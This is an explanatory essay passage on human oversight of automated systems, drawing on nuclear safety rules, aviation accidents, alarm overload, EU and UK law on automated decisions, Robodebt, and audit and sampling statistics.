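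The permit should also state how the logic treats the bypassed sensor. The two-out-of-three system in the earlier example failed in 2.8% of emergencies. Counting the bypassed sensor as "no danger" raises that to 19%, because both remaining sensors must then detect the emergency. Counting it as "danger" lowers it to 1%, but a single false signal will then stop the plant.

Under ONR's principles, operators should be able to start a safety system early if they expect a problem, and to step in if it fails. They should not be able to turn it off or down while a protection signal still requires it to run.

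### Thirty minutes without an operator

ONR expects a design to need no human action for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. If a fault develops faster than that, the response should be automatic. Operators may still act during those 30 minutes, but the plant's safety must not depend on their actions.

The figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand what has happened. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

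Suppose an alarm sounds two minutes after a cooling system is needed, and operators must have the system running by minute 50. They need 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and 10 to carry out the task. Under the rule, the designer cannot count the task as starting until minute 32, 30 minutes after the alarm, so it ends at minute 42, in time. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the task ends too late, at minute 52, and the designer must automate the task or change the plant.

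Other bodies apply the rule slightly differently. According to ONR, Western European regulators count the time from the event instead of the alarm. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes for work outside the control room. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), sets time criteria for whether an operator may start or adjust a safety system or whether the action must be automatic. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes the criteria as simple requirements for early design work, with deliberately cautious margins. The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's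 *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant checks and keeps track of the times it has assumed for these actions.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once considered requiring more automation at nuclear plants. In *Item B-17*, NRC staff assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. Even so, they estimated that the change would reduce the total radiation risk from all plants by less than 3%, at a cost of $72 million. The gain was small because they assumed that operators took only a tenth of the early actions and that designers could automate half of those. They warned that the ratio of benefit to cost could be 10 to 100 times higher or lower than they had calculated. The NRC closed the matter in 2000 without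 a new rule, citing better training and emergency procedures.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows what can happen when operators turn down a safety system that is working correctly. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

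According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light on the operators' panel showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators thought the valve had closed.

A second instrument misled them. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains that operators learned to watch the water level in this tank and to take a high level as a sign that the reactor had enough water. But with the valve open, the level in the tank rose while the system as a whole was losing water.

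TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* recounts that about two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the high water level, feared that the system would fill completely, and cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then without water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

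The high water level had a likelihood ratio near 1 for distinguishing a full system from one leaking through the top of the pressuriser, because the level would be high in both cases. Pressure was a much better cue, and its sharp fall pointed to a leak. The operators had the pressure reading, but their training had taught them to rely on the water level.

The commission put only part of the blame on the operators. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but nobody passed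 the warnings on to the plants.

Under ONR's current principles, the operators should not have been able to cut the flow while a protection signal still required it. Such a restriction is safe only if the signal is correct.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the automatic action was wrong and the crews could not stop it in time. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

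On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, gave a false high reading soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The pilots could counter each push with a switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it.

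In principle the crews could override MCAS, because two switches cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit, used them and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, and the bad reading also set off several other warnings. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand.

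A sensor fault that is rare on any one flight can happen regularly across a large fleet. If a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000 and MCAS relies on that sensor alone, a fleet that makes 1,500 flights a day will have an unwanted activation about every two months. If MCAS requires two sensors to agree and they fail independently, both will fail on only one flight in 10 billion. The real rate of double failures would be higher, since a shared cause could affect both sensors.

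Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and turns MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. Turning it off is a reasonable default because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Designers can have a plant shut down when its sensors disagree, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying, so its default has to leave the pilots able to control it.

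### Überlingen and the collision-avoidance rule

Airliners carry a computer called TCAS that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. Above 20,000 feet, according to the FAA case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, it warns the crew 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

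On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people.

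The controller didn't know about either instruction. He was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart, and technicians had taken the main telephone system and part of the radar system out of service. The German accident investigators, the BFU, found that a visual conflict alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, but the alert was off and nobody had told him. His screen could not have shown the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was approaching from the left.

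Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS. According to ICAO (2002), a letter from the UN's civil aviation agency, the agency's 1997 training objectives already required pilots to follow the TCAS advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But training still wasn't the same everywhere.

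There had been a warning 17 months earlier, in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb, while the other aircraft, a DC-10, descended as its own TCAS instructed. The pilots could see each other and swerved in time, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747.

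ICAO then strengthened its procedures, as its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes. Pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The UK CAA's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also forbids the controller to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre by hand, but carries out the computed result instead of reviewing it.

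### Why two aircraft need one final answer

Pilots should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds of the advisory. In the remaining 30 seconds, an aircraft climbs or descends 750 feet. The figures in the table are for two aircraft that start at the same height, and they exclude the small vertical distance each covers while reaching that rate.

| What the crews do | Vertical distance when they pass |
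|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1,500 feet |
| One follows TCAS, the other stays level | 750 feet |
| One follows TCAS, the other does the opposite | 0 feet |

Either aircraft could safely have climbed, as long as the other descended. Identifying a hostile aircraft is a different problem, because one answer is right and a second opinion can help to find it. If each crew judges separately and picks the better direction 90% of the time, both will pick the same direction whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. The crews would do better if their computers agreed on a choice, even an arbitrary one, and both crews obeyed it, than if each crew made its own careful judgment.

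The computer also has more recent data than the controller. According to a safety notice to pilots reported by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Seeing the other aircraft is not a good reason to disobey either, because the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, as the amended procedures in ICAO (2003) warn.

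Pilots may, however, depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, sudden wind changes or nearby ground take priority. The computer can also reverse its own instruction if the other aircraft doesn't respond as expected. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says that a later software version was meant to address problems with this function.

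### Alarm overload

An alarm sends a problem to a person, so a control room with too many alarms is like a deferral rule that sends a reviewer too many cases. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the usual benchmarks, from the industry guide EEMUA 191. A control room should average no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and have fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

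In September 2022 a fatal fire broke out at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, which delayed their responses to critical alarms and led to errors (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). Human Factors 101 cites an investigation at Esso that counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift.

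| | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Recommended average, normal running | 1 at most |
| Recommended limit after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Toledo, average over 12 hours | About 51 |
| Toledo, worst ten minutes | 281 |
| Esso, average over 12 hours | About 118 |

At the Toledo peak, 281 alarms arrived in ten minutes, or about one every two seconds. If an operator can deal with ten alarms in that time, which the CSB treats as the human limit, 271 would still be waiting. Clearing them would take another four and a half hours, even if no more arrived. If the operator took alarms in random order, the chance of reaching the most important one within the ten minutes would be under 4%.

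At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The designers had recognised this problem but never solved it. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises that operators should have time to carry out a defined response to an alarm before the plant's condition gets worse. A message with no defined response belongs in a log. Programs can also group the alarms that follow from a single cause, so that one failed pump doesn't produce 40 messages.

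Averages can hide alarm floods. The Toledo peak of 281 alarms would raise a 30-day average by only 0.07 alarms per ten minutes. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records a proposal that the American alarm standard should set targets for individual floods, including their number, duration and peak rate.

### Inspection lines

On many production lines, a camera photographs every part and a program flags those that look defective. The line sets the flagged parts aside, so the people who check them and decide which to scrap don't have to do so in seconds. When defects are rare, most of the flagged parts are fine.

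Suppose the program flags 90% of defective parts and 1% of good ones. The table shows what happens with 100,000 parts.

| Share of parts with a defect | Defective parts flagged | Good parts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

The program is equally good in every row. If a factory cuts its defect rate from 1% to 0.1%, its inspection program will seem to have become much worse, because about 11 in 12 flags will now be false.

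Suppose the checkers at the factory with 0.1% defects confirm 90% of the real defects and clear 95% of the good parts. Without the checkers, the factory scraps all 1,089 flagged parts.

| | Defective parts shipped | Good parts scrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 10 | 999 |
| Program, then people check the flags | 19 | 50 |

Having people check the flagged parts saves 949 good parts but lets nine more defective ones through. It can't catch the ten defective parts that the program missed, because people check only flagged parts. If a good part is worth $5 and each check costs 20 cents, checking saves about $4,500, or $500 for each extra defective part shipped. That is worthwhile for a plastic bottle cap, but for a brake component the factory should scrap every flagged part or give the checkers a better test than looking at the part again.

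The factory could instead make the program more sensitive and rely on people to remove the extra false alarms. Suppose it flags 99% of defective parts and 5% of good ones. If the checkers are as accurate as before, the factory ships 11 defective parts instead of 19. But the checkers have to check 5,094 parts instead of 1,089, which at 20 seconds each takes 28 hours instead of 6.

The checkers may also become less accurate, since only one flag in 51 is now a real defect. If they confirm 80% of the defects instead of 90%, the factory ships 21 defective parts, more than it did before changing the setting. The earlier findings on airport screeners and galaxy photographs conflict on this point, so a factory should test its own checkers by adding known defective parts to the flagged ones, at the rate the new setting would produce, and counting how many they catch.

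## Legal duties of review, appeals and sample checks

A factory can decide for itself whether anyone rechecks a rejected part, but when a program rejects someone for a loan or a job, the law may require a human decision or at least a way to get one afterwards.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still let a program decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene afterwards, give their side and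 contest the decision.

In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the program produces. They advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights used to calculate it secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

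The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision because it played a "determining role" in whether the bank would lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. Another reason for the ruling was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful, even if nobody complains, unless one of the exceptions applies.

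A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The score is probably a decision if banks refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, but it may not be if they refuse 60. The court gave no cut-off. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that bank staff ignored the files, since careful officers would usually agree with an accurate score. Barot describes SCHUFA as a case in which bank employees never contested the score, but the judgment relies only on how often a low score led to refusal. To show that its officers really decide, a bank could record their opinions before they see the score.

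Article 22 was still unchanged in late October 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have dropped the idea. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that it was missing from an early draft of their compromise, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, lists the draft's GDPR changes and includes none to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. But negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs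 simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since relaxed this part of it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let a program make a significant decision alone if they inform the person and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

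Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling. A minister can specify by regulation which procedures count as meaningful human involvement.

The intelligence services have a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A veto button that nobody presses could provide that opportunity and so keep a decision from counting as entirely automated. It would be much harder to argue that an officer is meaningfully involved if the veto window is too short for the officer to check the case.

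Police forces can omit the usual safeguards when they would, for example, obstruct an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This protects a suspect who doesn't know about the decision and so can't contest it, but the reviewer doesn't hear the suspect's account.

### The AI Act and its two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article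 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people from camera images of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Authorities are especially likely to use such systems in these fields.

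The check works like two-out-of-two voting with sensors, and it has the same weakness when the checkers make the same errors. Suppose a camera system scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. It flags nine of the ten and 0.1% of everyone else. Each checker confirms 95% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones.

| Check | Wanted people confirmed | Other people confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are right |
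|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One person | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Two people, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two people, second repeats half of the first's false confirmations | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |

The last row is plausible because a false match often looks so much like the wanted person that it fools both checkers. If the second checker can also see that a colleague has confirmed the match, the two may make the same errors even more often.

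These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics, education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into products such as lifts and toys. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării* reported these dates when negotiators reached the deal.

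### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they expect people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, which most experiments suggest people do badly. An agency can then defend a faulty program by pointing to the employee who checks it, and the program's maker can blame that employee for the errors that remain.

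This matters most when the promise of human review persuades an agency to adopt a program. Suppose officials decide 10,000 benefit claims a year and get 500 wrong. A program would get 1,000 wrong, and the agency adopts it only because reviewers will check every result. If they catch 10% of the errors and add none, 900 remain. That is fewer than the program would make without review, but 400 more a year than the officials made.

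The main reply is that some reviewers do catch errors, like the child protection workers in Allegheny County, who had information of their own. Also, if the duty of review ended, the program might stay in use, and people would lose someone who can consider facts that the form has no space for. This is a good argument for review by people who have time and their own information, but not for review by just any employee at the end of the process.

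Green's proposal allows for this difference. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then examine the agency's case, and the algorithm would need democratic approval before use.

An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by hiding known errors among their normal cases. If they catch 12 of 60, the estimated catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 32%. That is precise enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch most errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true rate could be lower. The agency should test its existing procedure as well as the new one. Otherwise, it may keep a worse procedure because nobody has measured it.

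### Robodebt

The Australian government claimed back money from people who had received benefits, relying on a computed figure that its staff did not adequately check. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described the scheme, which began in 2015, in its 2023 report. Recipients had reported their income every fortnight, because their payments depended on it, but the tax office had income totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The program spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person didn't provide records to explain the difference, the average became the basis for a debt.

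Averaging works for someone with a steady wage but can produce a false debt for someone whose income varies. For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, the program calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefits. It claims back A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

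Officials had previously used the same comparison as a reason to investigate, and they could ask employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes from years earlier. Some never saw the letters because the department had sent them to old addresses. Having an officer approve each debt would not have solved the problem unless the officer also obtained payslips, because an annual total doesn't show how much a person earned each fortnight.

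Lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy had warned in 2014 that debts based on averages might not be consistent with the law. When the Federal Court approved a settlement with victims in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission described the scheme as crude, cruel, unfair and illegal.

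### What appeals find

Some people challenged their Robodebt debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so most people with similar debts never learned of his rulings. The department kept using averages until late 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

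An appeal has a large advantage over an internal review because the person affected often has the missing context, such as payslips. But appeals find only the errors that people contest, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment they should not have received. Suppose a program decides 10,000 applications, wrongly refuses 1,000 and wrongly grants 500. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and all of them win, the agency corrects 200 of the 1,500 errors.

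Appeal figures are also a poor guide to how well the program works. If another 200 people appeal and lose because the program rightly refused them, half of all appeals succeed, even though the program was wrong in only 15% of cases. If the agency then makes its form so difficult that only a quarter as many people in each group appeal, successful appeals fall from 200 to 50, although the program makes as many mistakes as before.

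An agency can correct more errors through appeals if it looks for the cause of each successful appeal and checks every other case with the same cause. A single ruling against averaging could have led the Australian department to reopen all the debts based on averaging. The agency should also wait for the outcome of an appeal before taking any action that would be hard to undo, such as an eviction.

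### What a random sample can show

To estimate how often a program is wrong, an agency has to check cases that it has chosen at random, whether or not anyone complained. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n random cases contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample falls just below 5% when the sample reaches 299 cases. An agency that checks 299 random cases and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or higher, a sample with no errors would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

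| To show that the error rate is below | Random cases needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a random sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. The sample needed hardly depends on how many decisions the program makes, so large systems need a smaller share of their decisions checked. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 260 error-free cases for 1,000 decisions and 299 for a million.

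The agency has to set the sample size and the number of errors it will allow before it draws the sample. Allowing one error raises the sample from 299 cases to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. An agency that finds an error among its 299 cases and keeps drawing until the error rate looks better can no longer claim 95% confidence.

The arithmetic also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker notices half of them, 299 apparently clean cases show only that the true error rate is below 2%. Checkers should therefore reach their own answer before they see the program's.

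A low overall error rate can hide serious harm to a small group. If a program is wrong about every applicant from a group that makes up 0.5% of the total, and right about everyone else, its overall error rate is still below 1%. It would pass the 299-case test 22% of the time. To detect such errors, the agency needs a separate sample from each group it is concerned about.

Checking a sample of decisions estimates the error rate but corrects very few of the errors. If a system makes 100,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.9%, an agency that checks 299 cases will find about three of the 900 mistakes. The people affected by the remaining mistakes still need appeals, or a wider review if the sample shows too many errors.

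### Risk-limiting election audits

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials use a random sample of paper ballots to decide whether to accept a machine count. If the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, the result stands. Otherwise they count all the ballots by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine's. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the method in the late 2000s, and in 2017 Colorado became the first American state to use it statewide.

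*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes a version that needs little more than multiplication. Suppose the machine count gives a candidate 60% of the vote in a two-way race, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials start with the number 1 and draw ballots one at a time. They multiply the number by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each vote for the reported winner and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each vote for the loser. These factors are likelihood ratios that compare the reported result with a tie. If the number reaches 1/0.05 = 20, the audit confirms the winner.

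In a tie, each ballot drawn is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or 0.8, so the number, which starts at 1, stays at 1 on average. Since it also can never be negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner actually lost. Officials can therefore check the number after every ballot and stop as soon as it reaches 20 without exceeding the risk limit.

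The closer the race, the more ballots they need. The table shows roughly how many it takes if the sample matches the reported result.

| Winner's reported share | Ballots needed at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 52% | 3,700 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

Georgia's 2020 presidential race was so close that officials counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand instead of drawing a sample, and the count confirmed the winner.

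The audit checks only who won. If a machine misreads 1% of ballots in a race with a 20-point margin, the result stands because those errors could not have changed it. That is reasonable for an election, which has a single outcome. A benefits agency makes a separate decision about each person, so it can't ignore an error just because most of its other decisions are right.

### An independent record of the truth

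A risk-limiting audit works only if the paper ballots are a reliable record of what voters chose. Voters must have marked the ballots themselves or checked them after a machine printed them, and officials must have kept them secure. If a faulty machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, the hand count will repeat the error.

The same requirement applies to any other check on a computed result. If auditors had compared Robodebt debts with the annual tax totals, they would have found the arithmetic correct every time. To find the errors, they would have needed payslips, which the averaging program had not produced and could not have altered.

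| Decision | Independent record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Election count | Paper ballots | Little, if officials keep the ballots secure |
| Debt for undeclared income | Payslips and bank statements | Records that people or employers have lost |
| Scrapping a machine part | Laboratory test | Parts that the test destroys can't go back into use |
| Granting a loan | Repayments | What refused applicants would have repaid |
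| Releasing a defendant before trial | Conduct while on release | What detained defendants would have done |

The last two rows are the hardest, because the decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by granting small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the program would refuse. A court can't randomly release people it considers dangerous, so researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes indirectly, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did in their bail study.

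Besides the record, auditors need a complete list of cases to sample from. In an election, officials know how many ballots are in each box. If an agency lists only the cases its staff reviewed, it leaves out those that became final without review, which it most needs to check.

An agency must also be able to act on a bad sample result. It can hold back a batch of 5,000 debt letters while it checks a sample, then either send them or have officers examine every one, depending on the result. This takes time and enough staff for the full examination, just as an election audit needs people who can count every ballot. But the sample can be small when a method is often wrong. If one in five Robodebt debts had been false, checking 14 random debts against payslips would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one false debt.
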